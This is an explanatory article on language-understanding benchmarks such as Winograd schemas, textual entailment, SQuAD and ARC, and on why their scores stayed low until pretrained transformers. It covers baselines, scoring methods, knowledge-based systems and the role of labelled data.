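# Language understanding benchmarks that resisted progress until pretrained transformers

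## What the tests asked and how to read their scores

Researchers in natural language processing measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Anyone can run a system on a benchmark and report the share of questions it gets right. Between 2005 and 2018, researchers built several benchmarks to test whether programs understand what they read. Scores on some climbed within a year or two of release, but scores on others stayed close to the level of guessing, or rose slowly, until researchers began to train large neural networks on raw text before showing them the test. Most of the remaining gap to human scores then closed in about two years.

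Scores rose especially abruptly on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of pronoun understanding that the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2011. *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz) reports that the best entrant in the 2016 contest scored 58%, after a correction for faulty input files. By November 2019 a system had reached 90.1% on the standard set of 273 Winograd questions, according to the timeline in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022).

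Those two numbers come from different questions. The contest ended after a preliminary round of 60 pronoun problems, most of them adapted from books. The winning method scored 52.8% on the 273-question set. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) lists that score beside its own result of 90.1%. The like-for-like rise is therefore about 37 points in three years, which is larger than the original two numbers suggest.

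### The questions

Textual entailment is the oldest of these tests. A system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. In an invented example, the premise is "The museum bought the painting from a dealer in Turin." The hypothesis "A dealer sold a painting" follows from it, but "The museum is in Turin" does not. A series of competitions called Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE) supplied such pairs from 2005 on, and some versions of the task split the negative answer into "contradiction" and "neutral".

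A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in one or two words, where the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. In the standard example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too large or too small. "It" refers to the trophy if the word is "large" and to the suitcase if the word is "small". The test uses one sentence from each pair, picked at random. Any rule that ignores the changed word, such as "choose the nearer noun", gives the same answer for both sentences and is right for only one, so its expected score is exactly 50%.

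Levesque also excluded pairs that a shallow rule could settle. Kocijan and colleagues give the example of a sentence in which women stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant or carcinogenic. Pills cannot be pregnant, so a reader can resolve "they" without thinking about the situation. A sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast is also excluded, because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together in text.

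The same content can appear in another format. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with WNLI, a set of Winograd sentences recast as entailment. In one example, the premise is that the city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence, and the hypothesis is that the demonstrators feared violence. The system answers true or false. This requires the same knowledge as the original format, but the task is now to judge entailment rather than to resolve a pronoun.

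Unlike all of these tests, the bAbI tasks come from a computer simulation. Characters walk between rooms and pick things up, and a small grammar turns their actions into sentences. For example, a system reads that John is in the playground and picks up a football, and must answer where the football is. Weston, Bordes and colleagues at Facebook AI Research introduced twenty tasks in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015), each aimed at one skill, such as counting, negation or finding a path between rooms. Answers are a single word or a list of words, and the vocabulary is about 150 words. A system passes a task at 95% accuracy, a threshold that Weston and colleagues call arbitrary. They designed the tasks so that the training examples would contain all the knowledge a system needs, whereas Winograd schemas draw on knowledge that appears nowhere in the question.

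SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset of 2016, pairs a passage with questions whose answers are stretches of words in that passage. A system has to mark where the answer begins and ends.

In Story Cloze, also from 2016, a system reads four sentences of a story and picks the better of two endings. An invented story might read, "Dana had an exam in the morning. She set her alarm and went to bed. The power failed overnight. When she woke, the sun was already high." The two endings could be "She rushed to school, afraid she had missed the exam" and "She was glad the alarm had woken her."

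In LAMBADA, a model must predict the last word of a passage. The dataset includes only passages whose last word readers could guess from the whole text but not from the final sentence alone. For example, a passage might describe a girl who lends her brother a violin and hears nothing for weeks, then end with "When he came home at last, he was not carrying the ...". Many nouns would fit that sentence by itself, but the earlier text points to "violin".

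The AI2 Reasoning Challenge, or ARC, is a set of multiple-choice science questions from school exams. A typical question might be why the handle of a metal spoon gets warm in hot soup, with conduction, evaporation, magnetism and friction as the options. The Allen Institute for AI released ARC in 2018, after several years of work on science exams.

### Three baselines

A raw score means little until it is compared with a baseline such as chance, the score expected from random guessing. Chance is 50% with two options and 25% with four, but it has to be calculated across all the questions when the number of options varies. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz (2016), in *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016*, did this for the 108 pronoun problems from which they drew the contest's 60. Of the 108, 74 had two possible referents, 27 had three, 4 had four and 3 had five. Guessing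 should therefore get 74/2 + 27/3 + 4/4 + 3/5 = 47.6 right, or 44%. A blog post, Artificial Detective's *winograd schema challenge 2016 results* (2019), puts chance at 45% for the contest itself. The winner's 58% was therefore about 13 points above chance, rather than the 8 points that a 50% baseline would suggest.

When the answer is free text, random guessing scores close to zero. A 120-word passage contains 120 × 121 / 2 = 7,260 different stretches of consecutive words, and a random pick will almost never be the right one.

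The majority-class baseline is the score from always giving the most frequent answer, and it can be far above chance. In the version of the Winograd questions in SuperGLUE, a later collection of language tests, each question has two possible answers, so random guessing would score about 50%, but Sakaguchi and colleagues give the majority baseline as 65.1%. A system that scores 60% on these questions does better than random guessing but worse than a program that always gives the same answer.

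The human baseline is the score people reached on the same test. It depends heavily on procedure, so "human level" on textual entailment could mean any of several figures. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) gave crowdworkers brief instructions and 20 practice examples, collected five answers per question, and took the majority vote, which scored 93.6% on RTE. The organisers of the RTE competitions had earlier reported agreement between their own annotators of 80% in the first edition and 97% in the fifth.

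Taking a majority vote is enough to raise the human score on a test. The usual human figure for Winograd schemas, 92.1%, is an average over individual crowdworkers. If three people are each right 92.1% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 98.2% of the time. The true gain is smaller because real mistakes cluster on badly written questions. Sakaguchi and colleagues report 96.5% for people on the same schemas, presumably using a majority vote of three, as they did on their own new test.

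Human scores also depend on which questions were kept. The 19 people who tried the 108 pronoun problems averaged 90.9%. The organisers then picked 60 problems on which nearly everyone had agreed, and the same people's answers to those were 96.75% correct, though Davis and colleagues say this number is not a statistically sound measure. Human scores on Story Cloze and LAMBADA are high because of a similar filter. Nobody measured human performance on bAbI, but Weston and colleagues reason that a person who can read the language could get everything right.

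| Test | Year | Answer format | Chance baseline | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual entailment (RTE) | 2005 | Follows or does not follow | 50% if balanced | 93.6%, majority vote of five |
| Winograd schemas | 2011 | One of two nouns | 50% | 92.1% or 96.5% |
| bAbI | 2015 | One word or a list | About 50% for yes/no, about 17% for one of six places | 100%, assumed |
| SQuAD | 2016 | Words copied from the passage | Near 0 | One annotator's answers scored against the others' |
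| Story Cloze | 2016 | One of two endings | 50% | Near 100%, by selection of items |
| LAMBADA | 2016 | The missing last word | Near 0 | High, by selection of items |
| ARC | 2018 | One of (usually) four options | 25% | No standard figure |

### Exact match and F1

SQuAD has two scores because an answer copied from a passage can be partly right, unlike a multiple-choice answer. Suppose a passage contains the sentence "In 1871 Thomas Hale moved his looms from the city of Derby to the city of Leeds." The question is where Hale moved his looms, and the reference answer, written by a person, is "the city of Leeds". A system answers "Leeds".

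Exact match gives 1 if the system's answer and the reference answer are identical, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", and 0 otherwise. If one answer is "Leeds" and the other is "city of Leeds", the system gets 0.

F1 gives credit for shared words. Precision is the share of the system's words that appear in the reference, here 1 out of 1. Recall is the share of the reference's words that the system found, here 1 out of 3. F1 combines them:

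F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × ⅓ / (1 + ⅓) = 0.5

A second system answers "the city of Derby", which is wrong. It shares "city" and "of" with the reference, so precision and recall are both ⅔, and its F1 is 0.67, higher than the correct answer's. SQuAD reduces this problem by collecting several reference answers per question and counting the best match. If another annotator had written just "Leeds", the first system would get full marks on both measures. These oddities mostly average out over thousands of questions, but F1 still measures word overlap, and it is always at least as high as exact match.

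### How far luck can carry a score

The Winograd set is small enough that luck matters. If a system has probability *p* of getting each of *n* questions right, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a guesser on 273 two-way questions this is √(0.25/273) = 0.030, or about 3 points. Roughly 95% of guessers will land between 44% and 56%. The 52.8% from 2016 is within one standard error of a coin, while the 90.1% from 2019 is about thirteen above it. (The formula assumes that the questions are independent, which is only roughly true of sentences that come in pairs.)

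Trying several systems and reporting the best makes a high score by chance more likely. *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (Trichelair, Emami and colleagues, 2018) calculates that one random classifier has a probability of about 0.04 of getting more than 150 of the 273 questions right, and so passing 55%. With ten random classifiers, the probability that at least one passes 55% is 1 − P(X ≤ 150)¹⁰ = 0.37, where X is the number of correct answers from a single classifier. The Winograd set has no separate questions for tuning a system, so a team that compared ten variants on the test itself and published the best result ran this risk.

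Kocijan and colleagues, who include the set's main author, answer that it was meant to separate people at around 95% from programs at around 50%, not to resolve small differences. For that purpose 100 questions are plenty, because a system whose true accuracy was 95% would score as low as 50% on them with a probability of around 10⁻³⁶. Both sides are right, since a reported gain of three points in 2017 could easily be noise but the rise to 90% could not. The set cannot show whether the 2019 system had caught up with people. At 90% the standard error is 1.8 points, so 90.1% is hard to tell apart from a human baseline of 92.1% but clearly below one of 96.5%.

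### The systems

A language model assigns probabilities to words given the words before or around them. After training on enough text, it will give "suitcase" a higher probability than "opinion" after "she packed her". To answer a Winograd question with such a model, a program replaces the pronoun with each candidate, multiplies the probabilities of all the words in each resulting sentence, and picks the candidate whose sentence is more probable.

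Pretraining means training a network on a large body of general data, usually raw text, before training it on a specific task. For a language model this needs no human labelling, because the model learns to predict hidden or upcoming words, and the text contains the right answers. Fine-tuning then continues the training on labelled examples of the task, so the network starts from what it learned in pretraining rather than from random numbers.

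The LSTM (long short-term memory) was the standard network for language before the transformer. It processes words in order and updates its memory after each one. To use information from the start of a passage at the end, it has to retain that information through all the updates in between.

The transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, connects every position in a text directly to every other instead of passing information along word by word. It does this through attention, a weighted average in which the network computes how much each word should count. All positions can be processed in parallel during training, which makes it practical to train on very large amounts of text.

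In June 2018, OpenAI released GPT, a transformer pretrained to predict each word from the words before it and then fine-tuned separately for each task. Google followed that October with BERT, which is pretrained to fill in hidden words from the context on both sides. To fine-tune BERT for questions with two candidate answers, Sakaguchi and colleagues fed it the sentence with each candidate filled in and trained a small classifier on its output to choose between them. They reached 90.1% with RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more pretraining, after fine-tuning it on a large set of similar questions.

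### Four explanations

There are four main reasons some of these tests resisted progress for so long, and more than one may apply to the same test.

- Systems lacked the everyday knowledge that the questions call on, and the means to reason with it.
- The tests came with too few labelled examples for a system to learn the task from them.
- Raw text already contained much of what systems needed, but before 2018 researchers had no good way to carry what a network learned from it over to a new task.
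- The tests were faulty, so that their scores, low or high, were a poor guide to understanding.

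## The view that machines lacked knowledge and reasoning

Many AI researchers thought that programs failed these tests because they knew too little about the world and could not reason with what they knew. Their remedy dated from 1959, when the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed that a program should hold its knowledge as statements in a formal language and draw conclusions from them by explicit procedures. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), judged this approach "the most likely path to success" on their test. They expected a successful program to need common sense about space, time, physical objects, emotions and social life, and they hoped the test would prompt new work on how to represent such knowledge.

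### Levesque's argument

Levesque's case for the test comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

- People resolve a Winograd schema by using background knowledge that the sentence does not state.
- No program can resolve schemas reliably from word order, grammar or statistics about which words appear together.
- A program that does resolve them reliably must therefore have the background knowledge and apply it.

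To support the premise about people, Levesque and his co-authors use the sentence that gave the schemas their name. In it, councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence or, in the other version, because "they" advocated it. The sentence contains nothing about why councils refuse permits or which group is more likely to want violence. Readers supply that knowledge themselves, usually without noticing, and Levesque and his co-authors argue that "using what we know is the only explanation that makes sense" of how they do it. This is hard to dispute, but how people find the answer doesn't settle how programs must find it unless there is no other way, so the argument depends on the premise about word statistics.

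The rules for constructing schemas protect that premise. The two sentences in a schema are nearly identical, so only the changed word can indicate which answer is right. That word could still give the answer away if it were linked to one of the candidates. The rules therefore exclude a schema that relies on "pregnant", which cannot describe pills (a selectional restriction), and one that relies on "fast", which is associated with racecars. Levesque and colleagues fixed the second by replacing the racecar with a delivery truck. Personal names work even better. In "Joan made sure to thank Susan for all the help she had given", neither name has any connection with giving. Changing "given" to "received" changes the answer from Susan to Joan, although the two verbs appear in much the same contexts. Levesque and colleagues called such schemas "Google-proof", meaning that access to a large body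 of text would not help much.

These rules forbid a statistical link between the changed word and a candidate, but not between the changed word and the rest of the event. In ordinary text, the person who thanks someone has usually received something. A program that counted how often the subject of "thank" is also the subject of "receive" could resolve the sentence about Joan, whatever the names in it. The definition bars only an "obvious" statistical test. When Levesque and colleagues had doubts about a schema, they compared Google's counts of result pages, though they considered those counts unreliable.

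One could reply that a program with enough counts of this kind has acquired commonsense knowledge, only not as formulas. Levesque and colleagues left room for that. If statistics over large corpora turned out to be a better way to gather common sense, they wrote, "so be it", although they thought that statistics with no world knowledge at all would break the spirit of the test. Their view therefore combines two claims that can come apart. One is that programs lacked commonsense knowledge, and the other is that researchers would have to write this knowledge down and build something to reason over it. If a network learned to solve schemas from raw text, that would refute the claim about writing knowledge down, but programs before it might still have failed for lack of knowledge. (Davis and Morgenstern later conceded more than this, namely that a program can solve schemas without having common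 sense.)

### The trophy and the suitcase

The standard example is the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large." To work out what "it" refers to, a program built on explicit knowledge has to recognise that the trophy is the thing going in, that the suitcase is the container, and that "because" introduces the reason for the failure. It also needs to know that, ignoring shape, a trophy of size *s* fits in a suitcase with space *c* if *s* ≤ *c*. Since the trophy does not fit, *s* > *c*.

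The word "too" is harder to handle. If something is too large for a purpose, making it smaller while changing nothing else would help. If "it" is the trophy, shrinking the trophy lowers *s*, and the trophy fits once *s* ≤ *c*, so this reading explains the failure. If "it" is the suitcase, shrinking the suitcase lowers *c* and makes the fit worse, so this reading does not explain the failure. With "too small", the program has to consider enlargement instead. A larger trophy would fit even worse and a larger suitcase would help, so "it" is the suitcase.

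In their history of the challenge, Kocijan and colleagues say the hard part is interpreting "too", and Davis published a separate logical analysis of the example. Even the derivation above assumes a meaning of "fit". Levesque and colleagues point to a far-fetched reading in which a small trophy does not fit a big suitcase in the same way that a big shoe does not fit a small foot.

Little of the knowledge written by hand for one schema helps with the next. In one, a sack of potatoes is above (or below) a bag of flour, "so it had to be moved first", which requires knowledge about stacking. Another puts a pillar between the speaker and a stage, which requires knowledge about lines of sight.

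### Parse, fetch, decide

Programs built on this view parsed the sentence into a structure, retrieved relevant knowledge, and used both to choose an answer. Sharma (2019) illustrates this in *Using Answer Set Programming for Commonsense Reasoning in the Winograd Schema Challenge* with the sentence "The man could not lift his son because he was so weak."

A parser turns the sentence into a graph whose nodes are words and whose labelled links record who does what to whom. Each word also has a class, so "man" and "he" are both persons. The program then needs a rule, which it stores as a second graph: if person 1 cannot lift someone because person 2 is weak, then person 1 and person 2 are the same. It tries to match the rule's graph to the sentence's graph so that everything in the rule has a counterpart of the same class. "Person 1" matches "the man" and "person 2" matches "he", so the program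 concludes that "he" is the man. If no rule fits, or if different matches lead to different answers, the program gives no answer.

Sharma wrote the matching step in answer set programming, in which the programmer states constraints and a solver finds every arrangement that satisfies them. This makes the program easy to extend. The basic version cannot apply a rule about someone "frail" to a sentence about someone "weak", but replacing one rule of the program with three new ones allows synonyms to match.

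Other programs used different methods for the last step. Altaf Rahman and Vincent Ng (2012) trained a ranker, which learned from labelled examples how much weight to give to Google counts, typical sequences of events and other evidence for each candidate. Peng and colleagues (2015) used integer linear programming, which assigns a 1 or a 0 to each possible link between a pronoun and a noun and finds the highest-scoring assignment that satisfies every constraint. According to the 2020 review by Kocijan and colleagues, these programs reached 73% and 76% respectively.

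Those scores come from an easier set of pronoun problems, which Rahman and Ng had collected under looser rules. *A Knowledge Hunting Framework for Common Sense Reasoning* (Emami, De La Cruz and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difference with the sentence "Lions eat zebras because they are predators." A program can search for "lions are predators" and "zebras are predators" and pick the phrase with more hits. Levesque's rules exclude such sentences, and Emami and colleagues found that this method fails on most, if not all, of the original schemas.

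Their own program searches for the events and ignores the candidates. For "Jim yelled at Kevin because he was so upset", it looks for web pages that mention both yelling and being upset. In one result, the writer got upset with a woman and started to yell at her. The same person was upset and yelled, which is evidence for Jim. The program collects such sentences for each answer and weighs them. It excludes any page that contains the word "Winograd" so that it does not find the schema and its answer.

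Emami and colleagues preferred searching for commonsense knowledge to storing it because they thought there was too much to store. They argued that a knowledge base would always be incomplete, and that even billions of words of text would contain too few instances of any particular fact for a neural network to learn it with existing techniques. They published this in October 2018, the month Google released BERT.

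### Entailment systems and their knowledge

Researchers on textual entailment had followed the same three steps since the first RTE competition. In *Recognising Textual Entailment with Logical Inference* (2005), Johan Bos and Katja Markert translated the premise and hypothesis into first-order logic, added background axioms, and used a theorem prover to check whether the hypothesis followed. They found that the prover depended heavily on background knowledge that nobody had in usable form, so they combined it with softer evidence, including the number of shared words.

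When COGEX, a prover from Language Computer Corporation, lacked the knowledge to prove a whole hypothesis, it dropped parts of the hypothesis, lowered the score for each one, and compared the final score with a threshold. In 2007, Andrew Hickl and Jeremy Bensley, at the same company, built a system that did most of its processing in the parsing step. It expanded a text into a list of short statements that the text's writer was committed to. To take an invented example, someone who writes "The mayor, a former surgeon, regretted closing the bridge" is committed to the claims that the mayor used to be a surgeon and that the mayor closed the bridge. The system then only had to match the hypothesis against the list. It scored 80%, the best result in that year's competition.

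In 2009 the organisers of the fifth competition required every team to remove its knowledge resources one at a time and rerun the system, to measure how much the stored knowledge contributed. *The Fifth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, by Bentivogli, Dagan and colleagues, counts 38 of the 82 submitted tests as valid, because the rest removed several things at once or removed something other than knowledge. Half of the valid tests involved WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and links the groups. WordNet helped in nine tests, hurt in seven and made no difference in three. It raised a system's score by at most 4 percentage points, or 24 of the 600 test pairs, and lowered it by at most 2 points. Across all the resources, removal lowered the score in only about half of the tests.

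The effects are small enough for some of them to be noise. They could also mean that the questions required little knowledge, or that the resources lacked the right knowledge. *What Knowledge is Needed to Solve the RTE5 Textual Entailment Challenge?* (Clark, 2018) supports the last explanation. Peter Clark wrote this analysis of about 20 test items in 2010, after entering the competition with a system called BLUE. In one item, the premise describes volunteers filling sandbags to protect Winnipeg from the Red River flood, and the hypothesis is that the Red River will overflow its banks. To make this inference, a system needs the rule that if a river floods, it overflows its banks.

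WordNet comes close to providing the knowledge that a flooding river overflows its banks. Its definition of "flood" mentions a body of water that rises and overflows onto normally dry land, and its definition of "bank" mentions sloping land beside a body of water. But neither definition places the bank between the river and the dry land, so a system can't infer that the river overflows its banks by chaining definitions together. Clark found the statements "floods can overflow banks" and "rivers can overflow banks" in two collections of facts extracted from text, but these statements describe what can happen, not what follows when a river floods.

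BLUE still answered this item correctly, which shows that a right answer is weak evidence of a system's knowledge. In another item, the premise lists a Russian cosmonaut, an American astronaut and the "U.S. billionaire tourist Charles Simonyi", and the hypothesis is that Simonyi is a Russian cosmonaut. Nearly every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, and BLUE wrongly answered that the premise implied it.

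Clark chose interesting items, mostly ones that BLUE got wrong, so his analysis does not show how often the test required this sort of knowledge. He also admits that knowledge-intensive methods had had little success in the competitions. He defends them by arguing that an intelligent system ought to be able to make such inferences. That may be true, but it does not explain why simpler methods scored as well as they did.

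### Scores on Winograd schemas

Scores on Winograd schemas depended heavily on who chose the questions. Sharma and colleagues reported in 2015 that an earlier program answered 49 of 71 schemas correctly, or 69%. They had picked those 71 because the program could handle the type of reasoning involved. On a different selection of 92 schemas, the same approach scored 50%. On WinoFlexi, a set of 270 questions written by crowdworkers, it got 38% right, got 36% wrong and left the rest unanswered, so about 51% of the answers it gave were correct. Kocijan and colleagues report these later results, which came from other research groups, in their review.

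Emami and colleagues tried to answer every schema instead of a chosen subset. They measured success by F1, which combines precision (the share of the program's answers that are right) and recall (the share of all questions that it gets right). They report an F1 of 0.51, against 0.3 for the best earlier system. This is only slightly better than chance, because guessing at random on every question would give a precision and a recall of 0.5, and so an F1 of 0.5. The earlier systems scored below chance because they left most of the questions unanswered.

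The review gives the program's accuracy on the 273 standard questions as 57.1%. This is consistent with its F1 of 0.51 if the program left some questions unanswered and the accuracy figure counts half of those as correct. Let *a* be the share of questions it answers and *r* the share it answers correctly. Then F1 = 2*r*/(1 + *a*) and accuracy = *r* + (1 − *a*)/2. Setting these to 0.51 and 0.571 gives *a* ≈ 0.75 and *r* ≈ 0.45, which would mean the program was right about 59% of the time when it answered. Random guessing would score 57.1% or more about once in a hundred attempts. Swapping the two candidates in a sentence hurt the performance of some neural systems but not of this program, which never used the candidates in its searches.

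Kocijan and colleagues call this the first better-than-chance result on the whole standard set, but they also report that in 2016 Nicos Isaak and Loizos Michael solved 170 of 286 schemas in an older version of the collection, using a mixture of heuristics and off-the-shelf language tools. That is 59%, more than three standard errors above chance. Programs that used explicit knowledge therefore beat chance, but only by 7 to 9 points.

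### The 2016 contest

The 2016 contest at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) was the challenge's only public trial in these years whose conditions the entrants did not control. The organisers opened with ordinary pronoun problems because real schemas were hard to write. In one problem, the writer wonders whether Peter is responsible for the captain's illness and may have bribed the cook to put something in "his" food. A reader has to think of poisoning to see that the food is the captain's. Unlike schemas, these problems do not come in nearly identical pairs, so sentence structure can help solve them, and the organisers expected them to be easier. They published 62 examples in advance.

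The winning entry came from Quan Liu of the University of Science and Technology of China. It answered 35 of the 60 problems correctly (58%), roughly two standard deviations above the score expected from guessing. The organisers awarded no prize, according to New York University's web page *The Winograd Schema Challenge*.

Liu and his colleagues had earlier extracted about 500,000 pairs of causes and effects from text automatically. For the contest, they trained word vectors so that a cause and its effect would have similar vectors, then trained a network on a general dataset of pronouns and what they refer to. The contest was meant to encourage explicit knowledge, but its best entry took its knowledge from raw text instead of using handwritten rules or giving facts to a logical reasoner. That knowledge was not enough for the standard schemas, on which the same method did hardly better than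 chance.

### Reasoning, or getting knowledge out of text

Sharma's 2019 experiments come closest to showing which of the three steps failed. He started with 291 schema questions and did the early steps by hand, then automated them one at a time.

| Parsing | Knowledge | Questions answered correctly | Share of 291 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | By hand | 240 | 82.5% |
| Automatic | By hand | 200 | 68.7% |
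| Automatic | Automatic, from web searches | 120 | 41.2% |

(The 2020 review counts 285 questions instead of 291, which makes the best result 84.2%.) Errors in the automatic parser reduced the number of correct answers by 40, and automatic search for knowledge reduced it by another 80. Sharma attributes the second drop to limited access to a search engine, so a better-funded attempt might have recovered some of it. The program gave no wrong answers at any stage, which is surprising for knowledge taken from web pages. Random guesses on the 171 questions it left unanswered in the last experiment would have raised its score to about 71%. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 successor to GPT, also scored about 71% on the standard set, without any rules.

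On these numbers, extracting information from text was a bigger obstacle than reasoning. In their review, Kocijan and colleagues similarly argue that extraction is usually the bottleneck, and that even slight noise at that stage can make a schema unsolvable.

But the 82.5% is weaker evidence about reasoning than it seems. Sharma examined all 291 questions, found 240 that could each be settled by a single rule in his format, wrote those rules, and confirmed that the program applied them correctly. The rule about lifting is nearly the schema with the names removed and the answer added. A rule for the trophy in the same format would be that if one thing does not fit in another because something is too large, that something is the first thing. This rule would not represent sizes or containers or explain what "too" means, because the person writing it would have done that reasoning beforehand.

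A builder of such systems must therefore choose between two difficult tasks. A program with a few general facts, such as *s* ≤ *c*, needs a strong reasoner to apply them to sentences nobody anticipated. If the program instead has one rule per situation, a simple matcher is enough, but the builder must obtain an enormous number of rules. Researchers in the 2010s could do neither at scale. Whether reasoning or knowledge was the bottleneck depended partly on which approach they had tried.

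Sharma's format did not suit 51 of the questions. In 26 of them, a program has to combine several facts. For example, Mary tucks her daughter Anne into bed "so that she could work". To work out that "she" is Mary, a program needs to know that a person in bed may sleep and that a parent whose child is asleep may be free to work. The other 25 require judging which of two statements is more likely. In one, Sam paints shepherds with sheep, and "they" end up looking like dogs. "They" are probably the sheep, because sheep look more like dogs than shepherds do. Sharma's rules cannot express this comparison, but a language model makes one whenever it assigns probabilities to two sentences.

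In a July 2019 paper, Sharma doubted that language models would get far. He expected that in a sentence saying a fish ate a worm and "it was tasty", such a model would take "it" to mean the fish, because "fish" and "tasty" appear together more often. By November, Sakaguchi and colleagues had a fine-tuned language model that answered 246 of the 273 standard questions correctly without hand-written rules.

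## The view that there was too little labelled data

Researchers who built neural networks had a simpler explanation for the low scores. A network learns a task from examples labelled with correct answers, and many of the tests came with only hundreds or a few thousand. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) made this argument about textual entailment. Each RTE competition had released fewer than 1,000 examples, and a 2014 dataset called SICK had 4,500 for training. Neural networks had never been competitive on the task, and Bowman and colleagues thought the datasets were too small to train them.

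Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, also held that there was too little labelled data for reading comprehension. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built *SQuAD* because they considered the good existing datasets "too small for training modern data-intensive models". If they were right, a network given enough examples would learn whatever the task required, and nobody needed to write down commonsense knowledge or build a reasoner.

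### How many examples each test had

Several of the figures below come from *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), which combined nine existing tests into one benchmark. Its version of RTE merges the data from four of the competitions.

| Test | Labelled examples for training |
|---|---|
| Winograd schemas (standard set) | None |
| WNLI | 634 |
| ARC, Challenge questions | 1,119 |
| Story Cloze | 1,871 |
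| RTE, GLUE version | About 2,500 |
| SQuAD | About 80% of 107,785 |
| MultiNLI (entailment, 2017) | About 393,000 |
| SNLI (entailment, 2015) | 550,152 |

The ARC figure, from *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (2018), covers only the harder part of the benchmark. The easier part has another 2,251 training questions.

Story Cloze also came with 98,161 complete stories, but these have no wrong endings, so they contain no examples of the choice being tested. Researchers began training on the 1,871 validation questions instead. *A Simple and Effective Approach to the Story Cloze Test* (2018) reports higher scores from training on these questions than from training on all the complete stories.

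Scores rose faster on the larger datasets. Rajpurkar and colleagues introduced SQuAD with a feature-based system that had an F1 of 51.0%, and within four months another group's neural network had reached 70.3%. *Embracing data abundance* (2016) describes a similar effect on the Children's Book Test, in which a system fills in a missing word. A training set more than 60 times larger raised accuracy by much more than other groups' new network designs had.

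Besides size, these tests differed in how hard their questions were to write. SQuAD's crowdworkers had about four minutes to write five questions on a paragraph, whereas even experts struggled to write Winograd schemas. Questions that people can write quickly may also be easier to answer, so the table cannot separate the effect of size from that of difficulty.

### Why networks overfit small datasets

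A network overfits when it learns regularities that hold in its training examples only by coincidence. Suppose a training set has two equally common answers, and a certain word appears in five examples. Even if the word has nothing to do with the answer, all five examples will have the same answer with probability 2 × (½)⁵ = 1/16. If 1,000 such words each appear five times, about 60 will look like perfect clues. In a dataset where each word appears hundreds of times, such coincidences almost never happen.

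A feature-based system with twenty hand-picked inputs can fit few chance patterns in its training data. A neural network can fit many more, because it can combine words in any way that reduces its errors. The LSTM that Bowman and colleagues used was small, but by a rough count it had 230,000 parameters, not including its word vectors. One RTE training set has 800 pairs, so a network trained on it would have 800 yes-or-no labels from which to set all its parameters.

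When Bowman and colleagues trained this LSTM on SICK alone, it got 100.0% of the training examples right but only 71.3% of the test examples.

### What SNLI changed

To remove the shortage, Bowman and colleagues built the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, or SNLI. They showed crowdworkers the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and asked them to write three new captions, one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the sample answers were that there are animals outdoors, that some puppies are running to catch a stick, and that the pets are sitting on a couch. Each original caption became the premise for three hypotheses, labelled entailment, neutral and contradiction.

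The photographs also helped with a problem in earlier datasets. "A boat sank in the Pacific" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic" only if both sentences are about the same boat. SNLI's workers described a single scene, so they could assume that both sentences in a pair were about the same things. About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 pairs. Other workers checked a tenth of the pairs, and at least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of those.

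On SNLI's three-way questions, where chance is 33%, the LSTM scored 77.6% and a feature-based classifier scored 78.2%, so neural networks had caught up but were not ahead. Both systems were still improving as the training set grew, and the LSTM's slightly steeper curve suggested that it might overtake the classifier with more data. The classifier also showed that a model can learn facts about a dataset from labels, as well as facts about language. After only 100 training pairs, it had learned that people who are playing are usually outside, which is true of most of the photographs described in SNLI.

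SNLI soon became a standard test for new network designs. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) credits it with encouraging work on attention and other techniques, and introduces MultiNLI, which replaces the captions with material such as fiction, government reports and transcribed speech.

Training on SNLI's half a million labelled examples of entailment gave mixed results on older tests. When Bowman and colleagues trained the LSTM on SNLI and then on SICK, its SICK score rose from 71.3% to 80.8%. They tried the same with the third competition in RTE, the original entailment test, but no version of the training gave a competitive score. They thought the 800 RTE examples were too few for the network to adapt from photo captions to news text.

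### BERT with fewer examples

Nangia and Bowman, whose human baselines appear above, also tested how much BERT depended on labelled data. Their crowdworkers had practised on 20 examples of each GLUE task, while BERT had used up to 393,000. To make the comparison fairer, Nangia and Bowman fine-tuned the larger version of BERT on at most 5,000, 1,000 or 500 examples per task. These are its scores on the two main entailment tests:

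| Examples for fine-tuning | MultiNLI, familiar genres | MultiNLI, new genres | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 86.7% | 85.9% | 70.1% |
| At most 5,000 | 76.4% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| At most 1,000 | 66.5% | 68.3% | 65.6% |
| At most 500 | 61.8% | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| People | 92.0% | 92.8% | 93.6% |

(RTE has only about 2,500 examples, so its first two rows are two runs on the same data.)

People do about equally well on MultiNLI and RTE, but BERT trained on all the data scores 16.6 points lower on RTE. Nangia and Bowman attribute this gap to the size of the training sets, and the results in the lower rows support their explanation. When trained on 1,000 examples of each, BERT scores 66.5% on MultiNLI and 65.6% on RTE, and with 500 examples the difference is 0.3 points.

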